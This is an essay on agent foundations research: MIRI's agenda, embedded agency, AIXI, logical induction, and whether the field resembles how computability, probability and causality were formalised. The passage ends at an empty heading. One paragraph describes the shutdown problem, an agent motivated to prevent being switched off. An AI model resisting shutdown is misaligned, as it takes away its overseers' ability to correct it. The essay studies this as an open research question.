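# Choosing a reference class for agent foundations: mathematics, physics or philosophy

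## What is agent foundations, and why compare it with other fields?

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Its researchers look for a mathematical account of what an agent is, how it should reason and decide, and what it would mean for its goals to match human ones. An agent in this sense is anything that takes in information about the world and acts on that information to pursue a goal, so a chess program counts as well as a person.

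The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, made this research its main focus in 2013. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They worried that an AI system smarter than its programmers would find strategies the programmers had never imagined, so that no amount of testing could show it to be safe. In one of their examples, two engineers used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and mutates candidate designs, to design an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that design.

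Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted a formal understanding to back up the tests. It would have two parts: an exact statement of the problem the system is supposed to solve, and an explanation of why this particular system solves it. The explanation has to wait until somebody knows how to build such a system, but work on the statement can start before then, and it makes up most of agent foundations.

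Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible continuations and works backwards from the end. Nobody can build the full tree, but trees and backtracking became the basic concepts of computer chess. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to do the same for general intelligence. They granted that engineers have often built things before understanding them, and argued only against doing so where mistakes kill people. They also picked problems that they thought were concrete and open to immediate progress, which does not mean they expected anyone to solve them soon.

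### An agent inside its own world

Most of the difficulty comes from the fact that a real agent is part of the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain this in *Embedded Agency* with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, sending in button presses and getting back pixels. He is outside the game, and his mind is large enough to hold every game he might be playing, so he can work out what each sequence of presses would lead to and choose the best. He never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change.

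The exact version of Alexei is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards, without knowing which environment it faces. It considers every computer program that could be generating what it observes and gives a program of length *n* bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward under those weights. Under certain assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI itself is uncomputable, so no program in any of the worlds it considers could be AIXI, and it cannot represent itself as part of the world.

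AIXI chooses by comparing what would happen under each action. Emmy's action, however, is itself a fact about her environment. She will take only one, and if she knows herself well, she may be able to work out in advance which it will be. It is therefore unclear what it means to ask what would happen if she did something else.

Demski and Garrabrant show that this can fail even in a simple choice. A program can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it is designed to get as much money as possible. If it assigns probability one to taking the ten, it must assign probability zero to taking the five. The usual formula for the expected result of an action divides by the probability of that action, so for taking the five it gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

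A program that reasons by logical proof can do worse. Suppose it searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it proves one in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get five dollars, and if I take the ten I get nothing."

- If P had a proof, the program would find it and take the five.
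- The first half of P would then be true. So would the second half, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the program does not take the ten.
- So a proof of P would make P true, and the program's own logic is strong enough to establish this.
- By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P.

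P therefore has a proof. Given enough time, the program finds it and takes the five, so letting the program search longer does not prevent the mistake.

Emmy's size causes a separate problem. Bayesian reasoning, the standard method of learning from evidence, starts with a large collection of hypotheses and discards those that the observations contradict. Many of its mathematical guarantees assume that one of these hypotheses is true. Emmy's mind is too small to hold a complete and accurate description of the world it is part of, so those guarantees don't apply to her.

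A world larger than the agent may also contain copies of it. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a deterministic program playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Standard causal reasoning holds the opponent's move fixed and recommends defection, even though the two programs cannot move differently. (Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor replaces the copy, raises a similar difficulty.) Saying that copies must move together requires a definition of a copy. Does the same algorithm in another programming language count, or a program that makes the same move 98 per cent of the time?

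Finally, Emmy is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. She can alter herself, and she needs some assurance that she will still want the same things afterward. Her parts can also work against her. If she sets up a subsystem to make money for some larger purpose, it may pursue money at that purpose's expense. Demski and Garrabrant stress that these complications are connected. For instance, an agent can improve itself because it has parts, and in a world big enough to hold copies of the agent, its inputs and outputs can't be cleanly separated.

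People had long said informally that AIXI fails as a model of Emmy. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to state those failures precisely and prove that they occur. They worked mainly with a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its observations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that ordinary AIXI assumes one program for the agent and another for the environment, while the variant spreads its belief over single programs that generate both. The variant still cannot learn certain sequences chosen by an adversary to defeat it, and Wyeth and Hutter offered it as a demonstration of what goes wrong, not as a solution. Work on these questions continues, and people can now prove theorems about what was once an informal complaint. But the theorems concern how a particular approach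 fails, and there is still no working theory of Emmy.

### The list of open problems

The 2014 agenda and *Embedded Agency* divide the field differently, but both cover four problems. In decision theory, the task is to define the best available action for an agent that is itself part of the world. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has, like that of someone who has the full plan of a Rube Goldberg machine but can't tell which chute the ball will come out of. Reasoning about smarter successors, or "Vingean reflection" after the novelist Vernor Vinge, means finding grounds to trust a system whose actions one cannot predict, since a completely predictable system would not be smarter. Specifying values means getting an agent to learn and pursue what people care about, when people think in terms like "flourishing humans" and the agent's model of the world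 may contain no such concept.

Soares and Fallenstein point to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction as an example of what a solution would look like. Solomonoff imagined an agent outside its environment that receives one bit at a time and guesses the next. The theory specifies which worlds the agent should consider (all the computable ones), how to weigh them (simpler ones count for more) and how to score the agent (by its predictions). Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same three answers for an agent inside its environment, but nobody could supply them.

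This is a request for a formalisation, which replaces an informal notion with a precise definition that people can prove theorems about. A mathematician working on a famous conjecture already has a well-posed problem, stated exactly enough that others can check a proposed answer. Much of agent foundations has not reached that point. For example, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that it was not yet clear which properties an assignment of initial probabilities to logical statements should have, or which it could have. MIRI calls work at this stage "deconfusion", which means making it possible to think about a topic without talking nonsense.

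Agent foundations already had some results by 2014. Researchers had built programs that read each other's source code and choose what to do based on what they can prove about their opponent. Some of these programs cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma without being exploitable. Hutter and colleagues had also defined an attractive way to assign probabilities to logical statements, but two other researchers then proved the discouraging result that no computer can even approximate it.

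### What MIRI concluded about its own work

In 2017 MIRI moved much of its effort to new research directions, most of which it kept private. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, by then the executive director, wrote that this private project had "at this point, largely failed". The project, which was separate from the 2014 agenda, sought new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the process of repeated small adjustments by which neural networks learn. In the same update MIRI named two frameworks as its most interesting public work of the year, and both are directly relevant to Emmy's problems. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agency without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, covers reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true world.

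When Soares called the project a failure, he meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the inherent difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Slow progress was part of the reason for stopping, because he thought the whole field had to finish its work before very capable AI arrived.

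Yudkowsky took a darker view in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of an online chat from September 2021. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human ability in all areas.) When a participant asked whether the grim outlook came from technical or social difficulties, he answered that it was technical, in that he did not think developers could align a sufficiently powerful system in the months or couple of years before somebody else built an unaligned one. He did not assess agent foundations by name, but he credited people at MIRI with "some actually-useful notions here and there". He also remarked that, as far as he knew, every attempt to solve the shutdown problem had failed. This toy problem from the 2014 agenda is to design an agent that will switch off when someone presses a button, but that has no motive to cause or prevent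 the pressing.

By 2024 MIRI had put policy and communications ahead of research. In June it announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team, but as AI advanced they had grown steadily more pessimistic about getting significant results "within the relevant timeframes". The announcement described some of the team's work as "stellar". A staff member replying to readers' comments wrote that the leadership no longer had enough hope in the research to support it, but personally thought it was a net good that the research existed.

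It is easy to confuse the claims that a project failed, that there is too little time, and that the problem is intractable. The first is about a team and its approach. The second means that dangerous AI will arrive before a theory is ready, which can be true even if somebody solves the problem in 2060. The third is about the subject itself. Soares said that one project had failed, and in 2020 he still had some hope for the theory behind it. Yudkowsky in 2021 and MIRI in 2024 said that time was short. None of them said that a mathematical theory of agency is out of reach, and whatever weight their discouragement deserves as evidence, it is mainly about the speed of progress.

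### Forecasting from similar cases

There are two ways to estimate how long a problem of this sort takes. One is to take the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the case itself. For example, a couple planning to renovate their kitchen might list the steps with their builder: a week of demolition, two weeks of plumbing and wiring, and two weeks for the cabinets. They would then estimate five weeks in total.

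They could instead ask twenty neighbours how long their kitchens took. Suppose three finished within five weeks and half needed more than nine. Forecasting from the record of similar cases is called taking the outside view. The twenty kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases the couple groups with their own, and three in twenty is the base rate of finishing within five weeks. The outside view is useful because the neighbours' figures include delays, such as late deliveries and burst pipes, that plans tend to leave out.

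But suppose the couple's house is a century old, most of the neighbours' houses are new, and the four neighbours with old houses each needed five months. The couple will get a different forecast if they count only those four kitchens instead of all twenty, and they can't tell from the figures alone which houses are similar in the way that matters.

Forecasts about agent foundations face this difficulty. A forecaster taking the inside view looks at the problems and partial results above and judges how far there is to go. MIRI's leaders and the researchers who carried on after leaving both did this, and they came to different decisions. The outside view requires a class of earlier cases, and the founding agenda alone contains more than one candidate. Soares and Fallenstein compare their task to Shannon's, which took a single insight and a single paper. They also trace decision theory back to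 Pascal, through a line of statisticians and philosophers, and report that after three and a half centuries none of them had produced the theory of counterfactuals that an embedded agent needs.

People who judge the field's prospects mostly compare it with mathematics, physics or philosophy. Some group it with mathematical theories, such as probability and computability, that were once just as muddled but that people eventually completed. They expect researchers to find the right definitions and nearly everyone to accept them, but are unsure whether this will take decades or centuries. Others compare it with physics, where a few compact laws turned out to govern a great variety of phenomena. They expect agency to have simple laws too, which researchers will find partly by studying real agents, and they expect large benefits once someone finds them. Others see the central questions (what a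 rational choice is, what it is to have a goal) as philosophy in mathematical notation. They expect sharper arguments and more rival positions, but no agreed answer soon enough to help the people now building AI.

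## Does it resemble mathematical theories that were eventually completed?

For centuries philosophers argued about how people can learn what causes what, and some held that it always takes an experiment. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others showed that observations alone are sometimes enough, and engineers then wrote software that infers causes from data in seconds. In *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, used this history to explain what the organization was trying to do. He thought each part of the alignment problem lay somewhere on the same path from philosophy to mathematics to engineering.

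An example makes Pearl's result easier to believe. Suppose rain and a sprinkler both wet a lawn, and the sprinkler runs on a timer regardless of the weather. Over the whole year, rain and the sprinkler are unrelated, but among the days when the lawn is wet they are related, because if it didn't rain, the sprinkler must have been on. Now suppose instead that rain wets the lawn and a wet lawn brings out snails. Rain and snails are related over the whole year, but unrelated among the days when the lawn is wet. These arrangements leave opposite patterns in the data, so someone with only the data can tell them apart, as long as no coincidence has cancelled out a real connection.

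Muehlhauser also warned that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out". His example was Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which some very sophisticated thinkers had claimed solved the problem of learning from experience. It didn't, for reasons that are easy to miss. Solomonoff's theorems are correct, but they describe a predictor outside the world it predicts, so they leave out Emmy's situation. Agent foundations could likewise produce a theory that everyone accepts and whose proofs all hold, but which describes something other than the agents people are worried about.

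In *2018 update: our new research directions*, Nate Soares (2018) explained deconfusion by recalling his thoughts about infinity when he was ten. He was puzzled that eight plus infinity could still be infinity, because subtracting infinity from both sides seemed to give eight equals zero. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. At twenty, Soares no longer was. He was not a better mathematician than they had been, but he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others worked out in the nineteenth century. Cantor said that two collections are the same size if their members can be paired off. If eight people join the front of an endless queue, everyone else moves back eight places and the queue fills the same places as before. So eight plus infinity is infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity has no single answer.

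Soares concluded that people can pass such concepts on, and that a field grows quickly once they do. He also mentioned Archimedes, who could solve some calculus problems thousands of years before anyone had made the subject teachable. The example supports his point about formalisation, but it also shows how long formalisation can take.

### Can researchers do it without experiments?

In an interview with Will Petillo, Vanessa Kosoy gave a reason to expect faster progress. She studies algorithms, which are mathematical objects, so she can investigate them by proving theorems, whereas a physicist who lacks data about a phenomenon cannot produce that data by thinking. She also argued that experiments on today's AI are a poor guide without a theory, since a trend may hold for years and then break when systems become more capable or developers switch to a different algorithm.

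Kosoy added that the theorems have to assume something about the real world, and that this assumption does need evidence. Her account of deep learning shows why. Theorists have proved that some data are impossible to learn from in any reasonable time, even when a neural network could represent the right answer perfectly. Yet neural networks learn well from text, sound and images, so the real world must have some property that makes it learnable, which nobody has described mathematically. She thinks that physics and the other sciences probably already contain enough information to answer such questions, though she would still like theorists and experimenters to work together.

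Alex Altair (2025), who works in the field, wrote in *Agent foundations* that he spends his time reading mathematics, pacing about and trying to prove theorems, and has never felt the need to run an experiment. He thinks agents are like computation, which follows the same rules whether one does it with transistors or with pencil and paper. Altair argued that Archimedes could not have worked out the theory of computation, because nothing in his life would have suggested a computing machine, but that Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century contemporaries could have done so if they had needed to, without knowing anything about transistors. People today, he added, have plenty of experience with agents.

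An anonymous commenter objected that we find out by experiment whether a piece of mathematics describes anything real. Humans and current AI models are available for testing, the commenter argued, and a theory that explains nothing about either is unlikely to be right about more powerful systems. Altair replied that he worries constantly about whether his assumptions match reality, and that he will look for ways to apply his theory once he has one with strong claims. After a little over three years he did not have one, and he said he would not be surprised if it took a few more years.

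That is a reasonable answer about when to test a theory, but progress can still be slow in a subject that doesn't need a laboratory. Mathematicians didn't need one to define infinity or a limit, and both definitions took them a very long time.

### How computability got its definition

Altair's main precedent is computability theory, the study of what people and machines can work out by following rules. Mathematicians have always had methods that work by rote, such as long division. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists what an "effective method" requires:

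- It consists of a finite number of exact instructions.
- It produces the right result after a finite number of steps.
- A person could carry it out with only paper and pencil.
- It takes no insight or ingenuity.

The last condition is vague because ingenuity is undefined. For most purposes this did no harm, since anyone who claimed that a method existed could write it down, and other mathematicians would recognise it. But proving that no method exists for a task requires showing that every possible method fails, including those nobody has thought of, and that requires a definition of a method.

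The need arose in 1928, when David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for an effective method for determining whether any given formula of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not") was provable. They called this "the main problem of mathematical logic" and expected somebody to solve it. Several logicians found methods for restricted types of formula. Others, including the mathematician G. H. Hardy, doubted that a general method existed.

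One candidate definition had already failed. The primitive recursive functions are those built from very simple operations, such as adding one, using loops whose length is fixed in advance. They include nearly every function people calculate in practice. But in 1928 Ackermann described a function that anyone could calculate by rote but that grows too fast to be primitive recursive.

In 1936 the American logician Alonzo Church proposed two better definitions. One used a wider class of recursive functions, and the other used functions whose values one can find by repeated substitution in a formula. Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved that both definitions cover the same functions. Kurt Gödel, whose work had supplied much of the theory of recursive functions, was not convinced. Church wrote in a 1935 letter that Gödel found the substitution proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory".

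In 1936, when a "computer" was someone employed to calculate, Alan Turing based his analysis of calculation on a person doing sums. Such a person can distinguish only finitely many symbols, can take in only a few at once, and has only finitely many states of mind. Their next step depends only on their state of mind and the symbols in front of them, and consists of changing a symbol, looking at a different part of the page or entering a new state of mind. A machine can do all of this if it has a tape divided into squares, a device that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. So one of these machines can calculate anything a person can calculate by rote.

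With this definition, Turing could prove that some tasks have no method. The modern version of his argument supposes that some machine can tell from any machine's description whether that machine will eventually stop. One could then build a second machine that takes a description, works out whether the machine described would stop if given its own description, and runs forever if it would but stops if it would not. Given its own description, this second machine would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is impossible. Turing's own version showed that no machine can always tell whether another will ever print a certain symbol. For each machine he wrote a logical formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints that symbol, so a method of the sort Hilbert wanted would do what no machine can do. Church had reached the same conclusion a few months earlier by a different route.

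Turing heard of Church's work while preparing his paper and added a proof that their definitions agree. *Mathematical works of Vladimir A. Uspensky* (2020) reprints a passage in which Turing called Church's notion equivalent to his own but "very differently defined". Emil Post, working independently in New York, described almost the same machine that year. Every later attempt to define an effective method exactly has picked out the same functions.

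This agreement is strong evidence that the definition is right, but it isn't conclusive. The logician Georg Kreisel asked how anyone could exclude a systematic error, since equivalent definitions are either all right or all wrong. Turing's analysis of a person calculating persuaded Gödel, who had not accepted Church's definition merely because it agreed with another. So the case for the definition combines a direct argument that it fits the informal idea with the discovery that people with quite different starting points reached equivalent definitions.

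Gödel also thought this success was unusual. In 1946 he remarked that computability was the first interesting notion of its kind to have a definition that did not depend on the formal language used. Logicians could define "provable" and "definable" only relative to a particular language. If "agent" is like "definable", researchers may end up with many exact definitions of agency and no reason to prefer one. Mateusz Bagiński made a related point in reply to Altair, suggesting that agents might be more like the complex systems in biology, where one can prove some neat theorems but must observe or simulate much of the behaviour.

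### Turing had a question to answer

Altair wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation "so that we could actually build better computers", and was not doing mathematics for its own sake. One reader pointed out that Turing's practical work on computers came after his theory, and another recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing had devised the theory to answer Hilbert's question. Altair replied that he had not been very confident of his claim.

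Turing's paper names Hilbert's problem in its title. Max Newman, who lectured on the foundations of mathematics at Cambridge, recalled in an interview quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Turing's work began with one of those lectures in 1935. Newman had described a certain type of mathematical process as purely mechanical, and Turing set out to find what sort of machine could carry it out.

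Hilbert's question weakens the comparison with agent foundations because it gave logicians a reason to want an exact definition and a way to test one. When Turing used his definition to settle a problem that some of the best logicians had failed to solve, they had evidence that the definition was good, apart from whether it sounded right. Agent foundations has many small questions of this sort, but no famous unsolved problem that can be answered only by finding the right definition of an agent. Soares acknowledged this in 2018, when he wrote that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle" and that MIRI was still confused about how to name this one.

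In a dialogue published under the names Alex and Elizabeth, Altair said he expects success to come when someone publishes a framework and everyone who reads it agrees that it is right, as happened with Turing's machines and Claude Shannon's theory of information. No one would have to predict the result of an experiment. But readers could check Shannon's theory against telegraph and telephone lines, and Turing's machines against Hilbert's problem. If readers' agreement is the only test, they may agree too soon, as some did about Solomonoff's work.

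### How long did the others take?

The answer depends on when one starts counting. In the table below, the late start is a time by which somebody had posed a precise question or built part of the theory. The early start is the date of a much older piece of work on the same subject.

| Theory | Formal account | Years from a late start | Years from an early start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computability | Turing, 1936 | 8 (Hilbert and Ackermann's question, 1928) | 251 (Leibniz's proposal to settle disputes by calculation, 1685) |
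| Information | Shannon, 1948 | 20 (Hartley's measure of information, 1928) | 104 (Morse's first telegraph line, 1844) |
| Probability | Kolmogorov, 1933 | 33 (Hilbert's call for axioms, 1900) | 279 (Pascal and Fermat's letters, 1654) |
| Limits | Weierstrass, 1870s | about 50 (Cauchy's textbook, 1821) | about 190 (Leibniz's first paper on calculus, 1684) |
| Causality | Pearl and others, 1990s | about 70 (Wright's path diagrams, 1921) | about 250 (Hume's *Treatise*, 1739) |

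The middle value is 33 years in one column and about 250 in the other, and both columns contain only theories that somebody finished. For probability, one could also choose an even earlier starting date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* dates the mathematical treatment of probability from the letters in which Pascal and Fermat worked out how two gamblers should divide the stakes of an abandoned game. But *How and Why Did Probability Theory Come About?* (2020) describes an attempt at the same problem by the Italian mathematician Luca Pacioli in the late fifteenth century, and counting from then would add more than 150 years.

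People choose the late starts in hindsight, which is a different problem. The 1928 question looks like the beginning of computability theory because Turing answered it eight years later. In 1900 Hilbert had asked for a method to determine whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution. That question was just as precise, but mathematicians took until 1970 to prove that no such method exists.

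The starting date of agent foundations is also ambiguous. If it began with AIXI in 2000, it is 26 years old, younger than probability theory was when Kolmogorov published his axioms, even using the later starting date for probability theory. It has already taken longer than any theory in the table if we count from Pascal, to whom Soares and Fallenstein trace decision theory.

It can also be hard to say when a theory is complete. For two hundred years mathematicians defined a probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally likely cases. This works for dice, but people disagreed about what made cases equally likely. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2003) describes a series of attempts to replace this definition between 1900 and 1930, most of them now forgotten. Andrei Kolmogorov combined the best ideas. In his system an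 event is a set of possible outcomes, each event has a probability from zero to one, and the set of all outcomes has probability one. If no two events in a list can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities, even if the list is infinite.

Nearly all mathematicians accepted these axioms, but philosophers still disagree about what a probability is. Kolmogorov complained in 1963 that the axioms had worked so well as mathematics that many mathematicians had lost interest in how to apply them. A theory of agents could end up in the same position. That would be much worse than it was for probability, because people want a theory of agents in order to apply it to AI.

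The history of limits is more encouraging. To find the slope of the curve *x*², Newton and Leibniz in effect increased *x* by a tiny amount *h* and divided the change in *x*² by *h*, which gives 2*x* + *h*. Then they dropped the *h* and kept 2*x*. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley objected that *h* cannot be nonzero when one divides by it and zero one line later. Augustin-Louis Cauchy's textbook made the subject much more orderly, but still relied on infinitely small quantities. Karl Weierstrass removed them by defining the limit as 2*x* if, whatever margin of error you choose, the result stays within that margin of 2*x* for every nonzero *h* that is small enough. (In 1960 Abraham Robinson showed that infinitely small quantities could also be made exact, so Weierstrass's definition was not the only possible one.) By Weierstrass's time, mathematicians had been getting correct answers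 from calculus for nearly two centuries. An unfinished theory of agents might be useful too, although the mathematicians could check their answers against the motions of planets and cannonballs.

Shannon's theory also had practical forerunners. Morse code used short signals for common letters and long ones for rare letters. In 1928 the engineer Ralph Hartley measured the information in a message by the logarithm of the number of messages the sender could have chosen. Shannon allowed for some messages being more likely than others. On his definition, a message with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and a one-in-eight event carries three. He showed that this measure follows from a few simple requirements, and that any code that lets the receiver recover every message exactly must use at least this many bits on average.

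The biologist Sewall Wright likewise handled a special case of causality in 1921 by drawing arrows between causes and effects and calculating the strength of each arrow. His method assumed that effects were proportional to their causes. Pearl and others removed that restriction seventy years later, but philosophers still debate David Hume's question from 1739, whether causation is anything more than one event regularly following another.

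### The field's own results

Agent foundations has also produced some formalisations. We can ask about them, as logicians did about Turing's formalisation of computability, whether there is a direct argument that the definition fits the informal idea and whether different approaches lead to equivalent definitions.

The best known is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016. It describes how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Imagine a market in tickets that each pay one dollar if a certain statement is true, so that a price of 70 cents stands for a probability of 70 per cent. Each day a program proves a few more theorems, while traders, which are reasonably fast programs, look for mispriced tickets. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking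 only a limited amount. Suppose that a fast program can list an endless series of true statements whose proofs get longer and longer. If their prices stayed low, a trader that spotted the pattern could make unlimited profits by buying them. The prices must therefore approach one dollar, even if the proofs come much later. Garrabrant and colleagues also found an algorithm that produces such prices, though it is far too slow to use.

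This is real progress on the question of which properties such probabilities should have, which Soares and Fallenstein left open in 2014. The direct argument is good, since anyone whose beliefs a simple program can exploit forever is reasoning badly. But two logical inductors can give quite different probabilities to the same statement on any given day, because the definition restricts only what happens in the long run. The definition also changes with how fast the traders are allowed to be. In Turing's case, by contrast, every definition gave the same functions. Soares counted logical induction among MIRI's successes but called it only "an interesting hint" about how such reasoning works.

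The programs that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma began with the writer Douglas Hofstadter's argument that two perfectly rational players should cooperate because each knows that the other will reach the same conclusion. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz turned this into a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if the code is identical to its own, so one extra space in the opponent's code prevents cooperation. Patrick LaVictoire and other participants in MIRI's workshops found a better program, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and otherwise defects. Let P be the statement that two of these programs cooperate with each other. If P had a proof, each program would find that the other was going to cooperate and would cooperate too, so P would be true. P therefore has a proof by Löb's theorem, the same theorem that made the program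 in the earlier example take five dollars instead of ten. The programs cooperate even if different people wrote them differently, and an opponent that defects cannot exploit them.

Muehlhauser wrote that this work "seems" to have turned most of Hofstadter's idea into mathematics, and his warning about leaving things out referred to it. The program misses a higher payoff when it cooperates with an opponent that would cooperate whatever it did. The same researchers designed a more prudent version that defects against such an opponent, by also requiring a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. But it is easy to write an opponent that cooperates only with programs that fail this test, and against it the prudent version does worse than a program that always cooperates. The theorems establish how particular programs behave when each can read the other's code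 and search for proofs without a time limit, but they do not identify one program as the rational one.

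## What do lists of successful theories leave out?

Every theory in the table above ended in a formal account that people use, so the table can't show how often such efforts succeed. Nobody would think of adding a theory that its inventors gave up. Judging from the successes, when people have forgotten the failures or never recorded them, is called survivorship bias. (Lists of open problems in philosophy have the opposite fault, since they omit whatever somebody has solved.)

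The effect can be large. Suppose people have tried to formalise 100 notions and succeeded with 20. Historians record 90 per cent of the successes, because students still learn those theories, but only 10 per cent of the failures. Someone who reads the histories will then find 18 successes and 8 failures, which is a success rate of 69 per cent instead of the true 20 per cent.

In this example, historians are nine times as likely to remember a success as a failure, which multiplies the apparent odds of success by nine, from 1:4 to 9:4. If only 5 attempts in 100 had succeeded, the histories would still show a success rate of 32 per cent. Reading more histories wouldn't correct this. A reader who knew the factor was nine could divide the apparent odds by it to recover the true odds, but nobody knows the factor for real theories.

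Counting only finished work causes a separate error, underestimating how long the work takes. Suppose mathematicians posed two problems in 1900, solved one in 1930 and are still working on the other. Someone who looks only at solved problems will conclude that such problems take 30 years, although one of the two has already taken 126. The open problem is a censored case, meaning we know only that it takes longer to solve than the time it has been open. This error would remain even if people eventually solved every problem and forgot none. It also affects the middle values of 33 and 250 years in the last section.

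### Was computation a one-off?

The anonymous commenter who pressed Altair about experiments also objected to his use of computation as a precedent. Computation is an intuitive notion that turned out to have a neat formal theory, but there are other intuitive notions that nobody has managed to formalise. One of the commenter's examples came from the AI researcher Conor Leahy, who doubted that the word "metaphilosophy" refers to anything coherent. Computation might therefore be "sort of a one-off", and comparing agency with it assumes that agency can be formalised well too. The commenter similarly complained that people love to tell how some abstract theory in pure mathematics later proved useful, but never mention the far larger number that didn't.

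Another commenter, aysja, replied that thinking from first principles has an excellent record. Einstein arrived at relativity partly through thought experiments about simultaneity, Galileo worked out the idea of instantaneous velocity, and Erwin Schrödinger predicted that the hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal" before anyone knew the structure of DNA. aysja agreed that people forget the failures, but pointed out that they forget most experiments too. Base rates also don't measure how valuable the successes are, and aysja thought that concepts found this way account for a very large share of scientific progress.

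The critic answered that those ideas succeeded because scientists then tested them, repaired them and threw out their rivals. On this view, discarded theories are a sign that experiments are working. Someone who can't think of a relevant experiment can't find out that a theory is wrong, and can go on proving theorems about it indefinitely.

aysja is right that a low success rate doesn't settle whether work is worth doing. If one attempt in fifty produces something as useful as Shannon's theory of information, the other forty-nine may be a fair price. But that is a reason to fund the work, and the chance of success is still one in fifty. aysja's list can't tell us what the chance is, because it includes Einstein and Galileo and leaves out everyone whose thought experiments led nowhere.

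The critic went too far in saying that theorising of Altair's kind has "failed universally", since Turing needed no experiment to define computation. "One-off" is also too strong, since probability and limits have good definitions. The critic's point about testing is better, because a failed experiment usually leaves a wrong prediction that everyone can see, whereas a definition that doesn't fit its subject may never be contradicted by anything. Altair remarked that even more work is thrown away before it becomes a theorem than after. That earlier work leaves almost no record, so anyone counting failures has to start with the famous ones.

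### Leibniz's universal language

Gottfried Leibniz wanted to formalise thought. Several of his contemporaries had designed universal languages, for instance by numbering all the words in a Latin dictionary. Couturat (2012), in *The Logic of Leibniz*, a translation of a French book from 1901, explains that Leibniz wanted the sign for each concept to display its definition. He planned to break every concept down into simple ones, much as one factors a number into primes. In one version, the signs were numbers. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "man", defined as a rational animal, is 6, and every man is an animal because 6 is divisible by 2. People who disagreed would be able to calculate the answer. Leibniz thought that a few well-chosen people could finish the job in five years.

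René Descartes had already seen the difficulty in 1629, when he wrote that such a language "depends on the true philosophy". Nobody can give signs to the simple concepts without first knowing what they are. Leibniz replied that the language needed only the first principles of the sciences and could improve along with them. But as Couturat points out, Leibniz needed an encyclopedia of fully analysed concepts to build the language, and he needed the language to organise the encyclopedia. Multiplication was also too simple. It can combine "rational" with "animal", but it gives no obvious way to get from "David is the father of Solomon" to "Solomon is the son of David". In 1706 Leibniz admitted that he didn't know whether he would ever be able to carry out the project.

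Leibniz left behind several logical calculi, but the most important papers stayed in a library in Hanover until Couturat published them in 1903, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz*. Couturat admired Leibniz but concluded that his logic had largely failed. By then others had built modern logic without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz’s Influence on 19th Century Logic* reports that George Boole published his main book on the algebra of logic in 1854 and learned more than a year later that Leibniz had anticipated part of it. Gottlob Frege knew of Leibniz's idea of a universal language when he published his own logical notation in 1879, but thought the idea too ambitious for Leibniz to have achieved alone.

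Yet the table in the last section lists Leibniz's proposal as an early step toward computability. Once a theory succeeds, people tend to redescribe earlier failures as first steps. Those attempts are then no longer counted as failures, even though people still remember them.

### Hilbert's programme

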